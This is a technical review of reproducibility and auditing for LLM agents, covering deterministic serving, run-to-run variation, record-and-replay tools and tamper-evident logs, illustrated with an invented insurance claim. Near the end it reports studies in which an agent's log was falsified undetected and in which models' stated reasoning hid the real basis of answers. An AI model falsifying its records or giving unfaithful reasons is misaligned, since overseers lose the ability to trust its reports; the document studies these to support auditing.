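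2. After a fixed number of tokens, often 32 or 64, it runs them through the model again in a block of constant size, so the order of addition is always the same.
3. It releases the tokens up to the first disagreement, together with the token that the check produced at that point. It discards the rest and continues from there.

The check is much faster than generating the tokens, because the model can process a whole block at once. With one deterministic request among 11, LLM-42 ran at 911 tokens a second. When every request had to be deterministic, Zhao and colleagues found that it was slower than batch-invariant kernels, and that the server had to discard between 18% and 45% of its fast tokens, depending on the model.

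CoRun, their own system, keeps most of the standard kernels and holds the batch size constant, because most kernels then give a request the same result in any position. The server processes each prompt by itself, then generates the answers in batches that always have 256 places, filling empty places with dummy tokens. In one test with 32 requests, generating the next token for each took 19.4 milliseconds with standard software, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with CoRun. When traffic is light, much of the computation goes to dummy tokens, so CoRun would suit an insurer that reruns thousands of stored claims overnight better than one that answers customers as they write in.

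The newest of these systems has the lowest overhead. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) observed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant individually, and that answers vary because the serving software switches between kernels as the batch changes. Before the service starts, Detent tests which kernel choices are fastest for the expected traffic and fixes them.

| Method | What stays constant | Reported cost against standard software | Where it does badly |
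|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's kernels | Order of addition in each kernel | 62% more time | Very small batches |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Order of addition in each kernel | 34% more time on average | Slows requests that don't need it |
| LLM-42 | Size of the block that it checks | 2% fewer tokens a second with one deterministic request in 11 | Most requests need determinism |
| CoRun | Size of the batch | 68% more time per generation step in one test | Light or uneven traffic |
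| Detent | Choice of kernel | 4–17% more time per token | Traffic unlike that used for tuning |

These figures come from different models, chips and workloads, so they give only a rough ranking. The slowdown from SGLang's deterministic mode, for example, varies widely with the setup. Gond and colleagues measured a loss of 24–36% in tokens per second on one GPU, whereas Xin and colleagues found that each token took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long on four GPUs. Some of the worst results came from overloaded servers, where the queue of requests kept growing. Most of the figures also come from developers testing their own systems. Even so, the slowdown from determinism seems to have shrunk a good deal since 2025.

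A "deterministic" mode may not be deterministic for a particular model. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, compared scores bit by bit in SGLang and in vLLM, another open-source serving program, while they changed the batch, the division of the prompt and the use of cached text. With Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four deterministic configurations passed every test. With Gemma 3 4B, all four failed some comparisons in every category. A mismatch in the scores may not change any words, but it shows that the guarantee doesn't hold. Their own engine, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons but is slower than SGLang's deterministic mode. They also wrote a computer-checked proof that Vosti is deterministic under stated assumptions.

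All these methods change the serving software. An insurer can adopt one if it runs an open model on its own machines, but with a hosted model it depends on the provider to do so.

### What seeds and temperature settings control

A seed fixes the random draws but not the probabilities. In the storm claim at a temperature of 1, "reject" has a probability of 0.7311. Suppose the software turns the seed into a number between 0 and 1 and chooses "reject" if that number is lower than the probability of "reject". With a seeded number of 0.4, the claim is rejected in every batch. With a seeded number of 0.7310, a rounding error that lowers the probability to 0.7309 turns the rejection into an approval. Such cases are rare for any one token, but a long reply has hundreds of tokens, so one is more likely to occur somewhere in it.

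A seed also has to belong to a single request. If all the requests in a batch take their random numbers from a shared sequence, adding another customer's request changes which number each of them gets. SGLang's deterministic mode lets users set a seed for each request and calculates the random numbers from it. In Xin and colleagues' tests, this kept seeded outputs the same when every request in the batch used ordinary temperature sampling, but the outputs changed when another request used temperature zero or the top_p setting.

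Deployers can no longer set the temperature on many current hosted models. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, Suzuki (2026) sent requests to seven models in October 2026, with temperature and seed set to zero wherever the provider accepted those settings.

| Model | Temperature zero | Seed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Luna | Rejected | Accepted |
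| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Rejected | Not accepted |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Accepted | Not accepted |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Accepted but ignored | Accepted |

Ignoring a temperature setting is worse for record-keeping than rejecting it. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* warns that the service ignores custom temperatures, but a request that includes one still succeeds. An insurer's log could list "temperature 0" for every claim even though the setting had no effect. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* gives a similar warning about Claude 5 Sonnet.

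Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* advises customers to manage determinism through other controls, either the amount of reasoning or a JSON schema, which prescribes the format of the reply. A schema can ensure that the verdict is either "reject" or "approve", but it does not determine which. Suzuki used schemas throughout and also tried the lowest reasoning setting on eight deployments (each being one model reached through one service). The number of prompts with a changed verdict rose on seven of the eight, including at least three of Google's four. This is evidence against Google's advice, but it does not make Google's models the least reliable, because they were among the most stable to begin with.

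### A test on medical device documents

Suzuki works for a Japanese company that sells software for assessing documents about medical devices. Manufacturers must show that their documents meet each regulatory requirement, and in the EU they must keep the documentation for at least ten years. Suzuki had the models propose a label ("Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine"), a reason and supporting quotations for each requirement, leaving the decision to a human expert.

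Claude Opus 5.5 was asked five times in one day whether a document met the requirement that a study of blood glucose meters include at least two meters and ten measurements per glucose level on each. It answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times, although the request was identical each time. The "Satisfied" and "Not satisfied" answers quoted different studies from the document. Of the 14 commercial deployments in the test, 12 changed the label they gave to at least one of 70 prompts over two days.

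The cause isn't clear from these results. To test whether batching could be responsible, Suzuki ran an open model, Gemma 4 31B, on a single GPU and sent it each of the 70 prompts five times, with eight senders running at once. With batch invariance on, each prompt produced the same output every time. With it off and everything else the same, the text varied on 58 of the prompts and the label on 5. This is good evidence that batching alone can change a verdict in realistic work, although it doesn't show how much of the variation in the commercial services came from batching. Batch invariance made the run 18% longer.

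The model was only one stage in the process, and the software that read the scanned pages and found the relevant passages also used neural networks. When Suzuki switched off batch invariance only for the software that read scans, the extracted text changed in 13 of 42 scanned documents. Any later stage would then have worked from different evidence. With every stage controlled, all 776 assessments matched after restarts, changes of order and a move to another machine with the same type of GPU.

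Moving to a different type of GPU changed 34 of the 776 labels, even though the weights and software were the same. Reducing how much prompt text the server processed at a time changed 6 labels in one run and 8 in another when eight assessments ran together. A company that wants to reproduce a decision therefore has to record the type of GPU and the server's settings as well as the model's name. The tool is proprietary, and nobody outside Suzuki's company has reproduced the results. However, the comparison of batch invariance on and off used publicly available software, so others could repeat it.

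A deterministic system would make the storm claim much easier to investigate. If the insurer had kept the March weights, settings, inputs and type of GPU, one rerun should return exactly the March answer. If it didn't, the investigator would know that something in the system or its inputs had changed, without needing hundreds of runs to rule out chance.

### Repeatable and wrong

The same rerun would not show that the rejection was right. Suppose the insurer's system prompt gave the wind threshold as 85 kilometres an hour instead of 75. A deterministic agent that followed the prompt would reject every claim with gusts between the two figures, and would reject it again on every rerun. Qin and colleagues exclude correctness from their definition of determinism because a system can meet the definition while producing outputs it should never have produced.

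Xin and colleagues tested standard software and Detent, which is deterministic, on 1,319 maths problems. With one model, changing the load on the server altered the standard software's final answer to 33 problems, but its accuracy stayed at about 94%. Detent's accuracy was also about 94%. It got 77 problems wrong at the heavier loads, and would get the same 77 wrong on every run with those settings.

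Determinism can also hide how close a decision was. If a model gives "reject" a probability of 51% and "approve" 49%, a deterministic system at temperature zero would reject all 10,000 identical claims. At a temperature of 1, the system would approve about 4,900 of them. That is unfair to the customers it rejects, but it would at least alert the insurer that the model had no clear preference. With the deterministic system, slightly different wording on the claim form might reverse the result, and nobody would learn this by sending the same form again.

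The insurer can look for close decisions in other ways. If the provider returns logprobs, the insurer can store the probability of each verdict. It can also resend the claim with harmless wording changes or, as Suzuki suggests, deliberately vary the configuration of a deterministic system and see which answers change. If any of these changes alters the verdict, the claim should go to a human handler before the letter goes out.

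## How often repeated requests disagree on shared services

A hosted model usually runs on a shared service, where the same servers answer many customers at once. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, measured how often such services give the same answer to the same request. They had originally set out to study whether one model, the observer, could tell from another model's unfinished working whether that model's final answer would be right. This required an observer that gave steady readings. They preregistered this requirement, fixing the tests and pass marks before collecting the data. The observer never passed, so they could not test their original question.

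### Two failed tests

The tasks were arithmetic problems with one exact answer. In the first campaign, a model generated four solutions to each of 80 problems. The observer was a dated snapshot of the model Qwen 3.7 Plus, running at temperature zero. It received a quarter, half, three quarters or all of a solution and estimated the chance that the solution was correct. It answered with one of two letters, and the estimate came from the probabilities of those letters.

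In an early version, swapping the meanings of the letters tended to reverse the observer's ranking of the solutions, so Zhu and Zhang asked every question both ways and averaged the results. After this correction, the typical estimate changed by 0.7 percentage points when repeated, within the limit of 3. The order of the four solutions was much less stable. On a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order, the median agreement was 0.40, below the 0.90 needed to pass.

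The observer failed this test because many solutions were practically tied. In about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were all right or all wrong, which left little to rank. The smallest gap between two estimates was typically about three ten-billionths, so a tiny change in an estimate could change the order.

In the second campaign, the observer ranked ten solutions in a single reply. Zhu and Zhang sent 100 such requests, waited at least 24 hours and sent them again, byte for byte, to the same model name. The full ranking matched in 78 cases, below the pass mark of 99. Every request succeeded, and the metadata they recorded from the service was the same on both days.

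The 78% comes from a sample of 100 pairs of answers, and the 0.40 from a sample of 31 groups of solutions. The two campaigns made 52,988 request attempts, including abandoned and faulty batches, and 52,574 of them got a response.

### One set of answers, three agreement rates

The same 100 pairs of answers look much more stable on other measures.

| What has to match | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Full ranking of ten solutions | 78% |
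| Solution in first place | 95% |
| Order of any two solutions | 98.6% |

Ten solutions form 45 pairs, and one reversed pair is enough to make two rankings differ. Of the 4,500 pairs in the test, 64 were reversed. In half of the 22 rankings that changed, the only change was a swap between two neighbouring solutions.

If the reversals had been independent, the full ranking would have matched about 52% of the time, or (4,436/4,500)<sup>45</sup>. The actual rate was higher because the reversals clustered in a few rankings. Zhu and Zhang chose the full ranking as their measure in advance. If they had chosen after seeing the data, they could have picked a measure that made the service look nearly stable.

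These figures don't measure the error rate for ordinary decisions. A claims agent picks one verdict rather than ranking ten options, so the closest comparison is agreement on first place. Even that 5% disagreement rate would not apply to insurance, because it depends on how many cases are close. The agent might reject a claim with a gust of 40 kilometres an hour every time but give different verdicts on a claim with ambiguous evidence.

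Repeated runs can also agree and still be wrong. In a later test, Zhu and Zhang gave the observer sets of one correct solution and nine with planted errors, and ran each set four times within minutes. The order of the correct solution and a wrong one changed between runs in only 2.5% of pairs. But when the planted error was between 0.1% and 1% of the answer, the observer ranked the wrong solution higher in about 21% of comparisons.

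### Other days and other providers

Zhu and Zhang at first called the next-day failure "overnight drift", which implied that the provider had changed something between the two days. To check, they sent the 100 requests five times a day on two days, at least two hours apart, and compared every pair of batches. The median agreement on the full ranking was 80.5% for batches from the same day and 80.0% for batches from different days. The original 78% agreement was within the same-day range of 73% to 83%, so waiting overnight did not explain the disagreement.

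They repeated the test over five days in August 2026 and got 81.5% within a day and 81.0% across days. Daily medians ranged from 78.0% to 82.5%, and nothing in the metadata identified the worst day in advance. But these tests covered only days, and a provider has far more opportunity to change a system in the six months between the insurer's decision and the complaint.

Switching providers did not solve the problem either. Zhu and Zhang sent 4,000 requests to four services and recorded the system fingerprint, or configuration code, where there was one.

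| Service | Full-ranking agreement within a day | System fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 87.9% | One constant value |
| OpenAI | 85.0% | 19 values in one day |
| Qwen | 77.5% | None |
| Mistral | 74.0% | None |

The models differed in capability as well as in provider, so the table doesn't show which company runs the best service.

Combining several answers seems more promising. In a simulation based on the measured variation, Zhu and Zhang merged five rankings into one by adding up each solution's positions. Two such merged rankings matched 98% of the time. In the storm claim, where a single answer is "reject" 73% of the time, the majority of nine independent answers would be "reject" about 93% of the time. The insurer would have to fix the number of answers in advance and keep all of them, because otherwise it could rerun the claim until it got the verdict it wanted.

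Taking the majority answer from repeated requests can't settle a tie, though. When Zhu and Zhang simulated repeated sampling for the first campaign's nearly tied solutions, even a design with 748,000 requests failed to meet the pass mark in all 500 trials.

### What the system fingerprint can show

OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) introduced the fingerprint together with the seed. It told developers that if the seed, the other settings and the fingerprint all matched, the outputs would "mostly be identical". In its own demonstration, however, five requests with the same seed, a temperature of zero and the same fingerprint produced four different short news items about Mars.

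Zhu and Zhang found that matching codes did not predict matching answers. In one run of 37 requests to OpenAI, they saw eight different codes. Answers with the same code agreed 85.4% of the time, and answers with different codes agreed 88.4% of the time. DeepSeek's code was unusually informative, giving a software build, a level of quantisation and a date. It stayed constant, but about one ranking in eight still changed. Qwen and Mistral provided no code to log.

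The fingerprint may be more useful for identifying a snapshot. Ristea and Mavroudis found that the alias gpt-4o shared 121 codes with the snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06, while no two of the dated snapshots they tested shared a code. If the insurer had logged a code in March, and someone had collected codes from the dated snapshots at about the same time, an investigator might be able to work out which snapshot the alias pointed to. New evidence of this kind may soon be unavailable because OpenAI has deprecated the fingerprint. Its current reference page, *Create chat completion*, also marks the seed as deprecated.

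### Three levels of snapshot identity

Zhu and Zhang propose that anyone who reports a test of a model should state, on a three-level scale, how precisely they can identify the model.

| Level | What identifies the model | What the record supports |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | A model name | How the endpoint behaved during the period of the test |
| L1 | A snapshot or deployment that the provider has pinned | The weights were the same, but answers may vary |
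| L2 | A hash of self-hosted weights, with batch-invariant kernels and a fixed hardware type and software version | Reruns should match much more often, if tests under load confirm it |

An insurer that logged only an alias in March is at L0. With a pinned snapshot it reaches L1, but it still relies on the provider's promise not to change the weights under that name. L2 requires the insurer to run the model itself, which rules out most of the leading models. Zhu and Zhang class both of their own campaigns as L0, which seems strict because the observer's model name included a date.

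They also tested L2 by sending the 100 ranking requests to an open model on their own server, using the serving program vLLM with batch-invariant kernels. When the server handled one request at a time, 1.28% of the rankings disagreed. With eight streams of other requests running at once, 10.75% disagreed, which was 8.4 times the earlier rate and similar to that of the shared services.

The 8.4 figure leaves out replies in which the model failed to produce a valid ranking. Zhu and Zhang had decided in advance to count those replies as disagreements. Under that rule, disagreement rose from 7.2% to 17.0%, a factor of 2.4. The effect of load is clear either way, but its size depends heavily on whether invalid replies are counted.

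Batch-invariant kernels should have prevented this, and in Suzuki's test they did, also with eight senders at once. The results may differ because of the software version or, as in Qin and colleagues' tests, the model. Zhu and Zhang tested one model on one type of graphics card and did not record the driver version. Their result shows that load can cause this much disagreement, but not that it does so on commercial services. A company that runs its own model to get repeatable answers should test it at the load it expects in production.

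### Variation across agent runs

Zhu and Zhang compared single replies, while Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, compared whole runs of agents that fix software bugs. They used 500 bugs from SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark that checks each repair with automated tests. They ran every combination of three models, two agent programs and two temperature settings ten times, for a total of 60,000 repair attempts. Between the best and worst of ten runs with the same setup, the share of bugs fixed differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the variation. Two of the models ran on the researchers' own installation, so shared services were not the only source of the variation.

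Results vary much more between runs on individual bugs than in the totals. One agent fixed 34.4% of the bugs in an average run. It fixed 52.9% at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five, so it fixed about 37% in some attempts but not others.

In one example at temperature zero, two runs wrote the same 93 tokens before one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run then searched a single file, inserted its new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and fixed the bug.

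Some differences between runs matter more than others. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so all the variation came from the models. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity between runs averaged 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for the details passed to them. Agents that used tools in a more consistent order completed 90.2% of tasks correctly, compared with 61.2% for the others. Variation in the details had no clear effect on success, partly because many differences were trivial, such as "Alice" and "alice". In the storm claim, skipping the weather lookup would probably matter more than wording it differently, though a wrong date in the lookup could be just as serious.

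Inconsistency can also warn that an answer may be wrong. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions. When the ten runs took at most two different paths, 82–87% of the answers were right, compared with 41–65% when they took four or more. An insurer could run a claim several times and send it to a human handler if the paths differ.

### Twenty steps in a row

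Small differences at each step can add up to a large one over a whole run. Suppose that a run has *n* steps and that each step, independently of the others, repeats with probability *p*. The probability that the whole run repeats is

$$P = p^n$$

If each step has a 0.99 probability of repeating, a whole 20-step run repeats about 82% of the time. At 0.95 per step, it repeats only about 36% of the time. For the three requests in the storm claim, the same two probabilities give 97% and 86%.

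The steps in a run are not independent, because a difference at one step changes the text that the model receives at the next. If 20 steps were independent and each had a 0.99 probability of matching, a run that failed to repeat would usually differ in just one step. In practice, most of what follows the first difference may change too. Multiplying the probabilities still gives the chance that the whole run repeats exactly, as long as each is the probability that a step matches when all the earlier ones have matched. Those probabilities can differ from step to step, and in Yagubyan's tests, 60% of first differences came in the first two steps.

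The difficulty of a case also affects all its steps. Suppose that nine claims in ten are clear and every step repeats, while in the tenth each step repeats with probability 0.90. The average per step is still 0.99, but 91% of 20-step runs would repeat, compared with 82% if every step had the average probability. Only 12% of runs on the difficult claims would repeat, and an average would hide this from the customers whose claims are most likely to end in a dispute.

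Chawla and Koul point out that retries and routing affect how many times an agent performs a step, so the number of steps, *n*, may also differ between two runs.

Finally, runs that take different steps can reach the same decision. Khatchadourian ran Claude Sonnet 4 three times on each of 50 invented data problems. All three runs had the same recorded decision in 84% of cases, but the same sequence of tools in only 26%. Some of those matching decisions may be defaults that the test program filled in. In one case, all three runs ended with the decision to quarantine a faulty trade record, but only the first called the tool that escalates a problem to a human. With another model, three cases had the same sequence of tools in every run but different decisions.

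An insurer that wants to know how repeatable its agent is should therefore rerun the whole agent on stored claims, using the original tool results where possible, and compare the verdicts and the steps separately. Multiplying an average rate per step could give a badly wrong estimate of how repeatable either is.

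## Recording and replaying an agent's past decision

A record made in March holds the text that the March agent received and returned, so unlike a rerun it stays useful after the provider changes or retires the model. The record also has to include the agent's intermediate steps. *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026) tested this on 44 records of agents that develop trading strategies. A language model acting as auditor had to find specified pieces of evidence, with the same number of lookups each time. When the records contained the intermediate files, organised by stage and linked, the auditor found all the evidence and all 44 decisions replayed correctly. It found 43% of the evidence when the same files were unorganised and 28% when the records contained only the final files, and no decision replayed in either case.

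### A record of the storm claim

The first table shows what the insurer could have recorded for its third request, which produced the verdict. All the entries are invented.

| Field | Entry | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 March 2026, 09:14:07 to 09:14:11 UTC | Whether a known fault or model change covers this request |
| Provider and endpoint | Example AI, its own API | Which host served the model |
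| Model name requested | example-2 | What the insurer asked for |
| Model name returned | example-2-2026-01-15 | Which snapshot the alias pointed to, or whether a substitute answered |
| Fingerprint | None returned | Which configuration answered, where the provider gives a code |
| Response ID | r-8841 | Which entry to ask the provider for |
| Full request | System prompt (version 12), claim form, policy, weather page, tool list | Whether the agent had the right rule and facts |
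| Settings sent | Temperature 1, no seed | How much random variation the insurer allowed |
| Full response | "Reject. The gust of 71 km/h is below the required 75." | Whether the model gave this verdict and reason |
| Software version and verdict extracted | Claims agent 3.2.1; "reject", found in the reply | Whether the insurer's code misread the reply or filled in a default |
| Human approval | None | Whether anyone approved the letter before it went out |

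The weather lookup needs its own entry.

| Field | Entry | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | weather_lookup 1.4 | Which code fetched the page |
| Arguments | Postcode of the house; 9 March 2026 | Whether the agent asked about the right place and day |
| Time | 12 March 2026, 09:14:05 UTC | Which edition of the page it read |
| Full result | Saved page, top gust 71 km/h | What the agent read, even if the service later corrects the figure |
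| Errors and retries | None | Whether the lookup failed |

Khatchadourian recommends saving both the sampling settings that the program requested and those it sent, because the two can differ. The second record proves only what the insurer sent, and the provider may have applied different settings.

The full documents matter because an agent can produce a correctly formatted verdict from incomplete evidence. Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, ran 60 cases based on consumer finance complaints through a three-stage system, first with clean evidence and then with evidence that was shortened, partly missing or contradictory. With the damaged evidence, the stages succeeded less often in all nine comparisons, while the share of correctly formatted outputs rose in all nine, although three of those increases could be due to chance. The study used one model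 and relied on its own outputs to judge success, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

An approval entry is only useful if it is clear what the person approved and which system wrote the entry. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical firm that says a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window. The firm's policy requires an approval, stored on a separate server, that names the recipient and the attachment. The server has no such approval, so the email broke the policy even if the person clicked to confirm it. An insurer that introduced human review would also need an approval tied to the exact letter, in a system that the agent does not write to. That approval still would not show that the employee had read the claim.

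### Running the program again with saved answers

With such a record, the investigator can replay the decision:

1. During the original run, the software saves the input and output of every step that might turn out differently next time, such as a model call, a tool call or a reading of the clock.
2. The investigator later starts the same version of the claims program with the same claim form.
3. Whenever the program makes a call, the replay software returns the saved output and contacts nobody.
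4. The replay software compares the program's calls with the recorded ones and reports any difference.

If the saved third reply in the storm claim contains no verdict and the program closes the claim anyway, the fault is in the insurer's code.

A program may also make a call during replay that it did not make in March, so the replay software needs a rule for calls without a saved answer. *The Log is the Agent* describes a strict mode that stops at the first event that differs from the record. Chawla and Koul's tool, Chronicle, answers the first weather call with the first saved weather result, the second with the second, and so on. It stops if the number of calls changes, but it does not detect a change in their order.

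Chronicle covers only the steps that developers have marked, and any other step runs live during a replay. If the claims program checks the current date against a filing deadline and nobody marked that step, a September replay could reject the claim as late, even though lateness was not the reason for the rejection in March.

### Testing a correction against an old failure

Chawla and Koul built Chronicle mainly to test corrections. In cut-point replay, as they call it, a developer picks some steps to run live with new code, and Chronicle replays the rest from the record.

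Their benchmark has six recorded failures, including a refund for the wrong amount, an email to too many people and a deleted production file. In another of the six, a customer wants to sell about $1,000 of stock, but the trading tool treats the amount as a number of shares and sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. The cut-point test replays the model's first reply from the record, then runs the trading tool and the second model call live. The test should fail with the faulty tool and pass once the tool limits the value of a trade.

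For all six failures, the tests failed the faulty code and passed both the corrected code and harmless edits to it. A test that replayed every step from the record failed all three versions every time, because it never ran the tool and so always returned the original mistake.

Chawla and Koul also made 192 small changes to the corrected tools to see whether the tests would catch them. The tests caught 51, including every change that let the original unsafe action through again. Another 110 could not have been caught by any test built from these recordings, mostly because a single recorded case runs only part of the code.

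These results support the method but give only a limited measure of its reliability. The researchers wrote the failures, corrections and tests together, gave each failure only three steps, and used simulated models with fixed answers instead of real ones. Recording added little overhead, at 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 kilobytes per step, though a real claim file with its documents would take more space.

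The insurer could use the same technique after the complaint. Suppose it adds a rule that a person must review any claim within 5 kilometres an hour of the threshold. It could replay the recorded March replies, run the new rule live, and check whether the rule would have stopped this letter, without needing access to the March model.

### Three operations called replay

NovaFabric, the recording tool by Seyedkazemi Ardebili, has separate modes for operations that people often lump together as replay.

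| Operation | NovaFabric's name | What runs | Question about the storm claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Forensic | Nothing | What did the weather page list? |
| Replay with recorded outputs | Mocked | The claims program | Does the program close the claim when it gets the March replies? |
| Changed-input experiment | Intervention | The claims program, with a substituted model reply | Would the program have paid if the model had replied "approve"? |

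The intervention mode is still experimental. A substituted model reply reaches the program, but a substituted tool result changes only the output record. The investigator therefore could not use the mode to see what the model would have done with a gust of 78 kilometres an hour. Finding out would require a live model, as part of the experiments that assign causes.

Two other modes, "exact" and "semantic", have misleading names. Both ran a model again in a September 2026 paper, but neither runs anything in the October 2026 technical report. There, "exact" checks whether the record contains what an exact repetition would need, and "semantic" compares the text of recorded responses. An auditor who reads that a company performed an "exact replay" should ask which version of the tool it used.

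In the September paper, Seyedkazemi Ardebili tested replay with recorded outputs on ten agent runs and saw no live model calls, but only two runs finished within five minutes. NovaFabric supplied the model's answers but not the tools' results, so the other eight got stuck trying to reach real machines. The October version can also supply recorded results for some kinds of tool, and by default it stops when a call has no saved answer. Seyedkazemi Ardebili has not yet repeated the test with that version.

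A replay that runs tools live can also do damage. If the claims program sent its letter during a replay, the customer would get a second rejection. NovaFabric therefore needs the operator's explicit permission to run any tool that changes something outside the program.

### What hash chains and timestamps can reveal

An investigator also needs to know whether anyone altered the record after March. A hash chain makes alterations visible. Software computes a hash, a short code that changes if the text does, from each entry together with the hash of the entry before it:

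$$h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1})$$

Here *e<sub>i</sub>* is entry number *i*, *h<sub>i</sub>* is its hash and *H* is the hash function. If an employee later changes the gust speed in the fourth entry, the entry no longer matches its hash. Replacing that hash breaks the link to the fifth entry, so the employee would also have to replace every later hash in the log to hide the change.

Someone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recompute every hash after it. They can also delete the last entries, because the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, as *BioFirewall* (2026) points out. The remedy is to regularly give the latest hash to an outside party, so that an auditor can compare the log with a hash that the insurer can't change.

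To add a date, the insurer sends the hash to a timestamping authority, which signs it together with the time. A timestamp from 12 March would prove that the record existed by then, so the insurer could not have written it after the complaint. This proof depends on who signed the timestamp, because anyone can create a timestamping certificate and sign any date. NovaFabric therefore labels a timestamp "unanchored" until the person checking it supplies an authority they trust.

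None of this guarantees that the original entry is true or that the log is complete. Whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that no later check would detect it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a similar recorder, explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal, since the recorder protects only the events that reach it.

Gaps in a record can be accidental. An early version of NovaFabric saved no network events, file events or human approvals in any run, and gave no error. Seyedkazemi Ardebili found the fault by comparing each record with a list of the kinds of event it should have contained. An insurer using that version could have sealed a record with every approval missing.

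### When the insurer holds the only log

In a dispute over the storm claim, the insurer under investigation also produces the evidence. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested how far such a log can be trusted. They added a hash chain to a coding agent's log and then made the agent's program falsify the log. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

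They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the framework. One of them, SWE-agent, loses information even in normal use. When a model sends several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. With one model, this or a similar omission affected 19 of 28 runs, and the saved records gave no sign that anything was missing.

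Careful reading does not reliably detect altered records. The best language model reader flagged 49% of the records that the researchers had altered and 5% of the unaltered ones. Panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%, respectively.

An independent second record worked much better. Dai and colleagues placed a logging program between the agent and the model, outside the agent's control, and also logged the processes the agent started. They compared the two accounts in both directions. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms of fabricated text on 84 unaltered records. The model's provider kept its own copies of all 708 model calls in that test, and every copy matched the outside log exactly.

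The insurer could therefore ask its provider for the March requests and replies by response ID, if the provider still has them. It could also compare its log with those of the weather service and the mail system that sent the letter. A logging program that the insurer runs itself helps protect the record from faults in the agent, but the insurer could still rewrite that log too.

Proving a general claim takes more evidence than refuting one. Suppose the insurer says that its agent looked up the weather before every rejection in March. One rejection without a lookup disproves this, provided the log of lookups is complete. To prove it, the insurer needs an independent list of all its rejections. Zhao advises auditors to call a claim "undecidable" when a required record is missing, and to report the missing record as a separate finding. If the weather log were lost, auditors could not conclude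 that the agent skipped the lookup, but the insurer would still have to explain the loss.

### What never reaches the insurer

NovaFabric records what passes between the agent's program and the outside world. Anything that happens inside the provider's service is beyond its reach.

One example is the hidden chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Anthropic never shows customers the raw text. Customers get an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which their software sends back in later requests, and sometimes a summary. According to Anthropic's *extended thinking*, an older documentation page, a different model writes the summary, and customers who need the full text should contact the sales team. The insurer can't read the encrypted copy but should save it, because Anthropic might be able to decrypt it in a dispute.

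Tools can be hidden in the same way. If the provider's own search tool had found the gust speed, the insurer would have only what the provider included in its response, which might not contain the page itself. For facts that decide a claim, it is safer for the insurer's program to fetch and save the page.

The insurer also can't record a system prompt that the provider adds after the request arrives. Replay still works because it uses the saved reply. The investigator can establish that the insurer's instructions set the threshold at 75, but not that the model received no other instructions.

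### Stated reasons and actual causes

Even the full reasoning might not explain the rejection. The recorded reason is that the wind speed, 71, is below 75. But the model might have based the rejection on something else, such as the customer's address, and given the wind speed as an acceptable reason.

There is good evidence that a model's stated reasoning can differ from the actual basis of its answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which reasoning models revealed their use of a hint in only 1–20% of cases. It also cites a 2026 test of 12 open-weight models, whose reasoning was faithful to the actual basis of the answer between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models do better than other models but are still far from perfect.

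The stated reasons can mislead in different ways. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested models on tasks that required them to stay faithful to a source. In 65.1% of its reasoning traces, Claude Sonnet produced an argument that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o's most common failure was to depart from the source without mentioning it. DeepSeek-V3 was faithful in 81.3% of cases. Some of these models are older, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The problem also occurs without artificial hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found reasoning in more ordinary requests that left out important parts of the decision.

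*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which a step counts as part of the explanation only if the answer depends on it. If the investigator changes "the gust is below the threshold" to its opposite and the model still writes "reject", the wind speed was not the reason. The investigator needs a live model to run this test, so a saved record is not enough.

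The stated reason is still worth keeping because the insurer gave it to the customer, who is entitled to ask whether it is correct. The investigator can check it against the saved policy and weather page. If the gust was 71 and the policy requires 75, the rejection was justified under the policy, even if the model reached it in some other way.

### Deleting personal data

A complete record of the claim contains the customer's name, address and perhaps bank details, which the insurer may later have to delete. Removing an entry would break the hash chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026) avoids this by encrypting the sensitive content and computing the chain from hashes of the content and the decisions. When the retention period ends, the software clears the encrypted content and leaves the rest. The chain remains valid, and the insurer can still prove that it rejected a claim on 12 March, but it can no longer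 show what the agent read.

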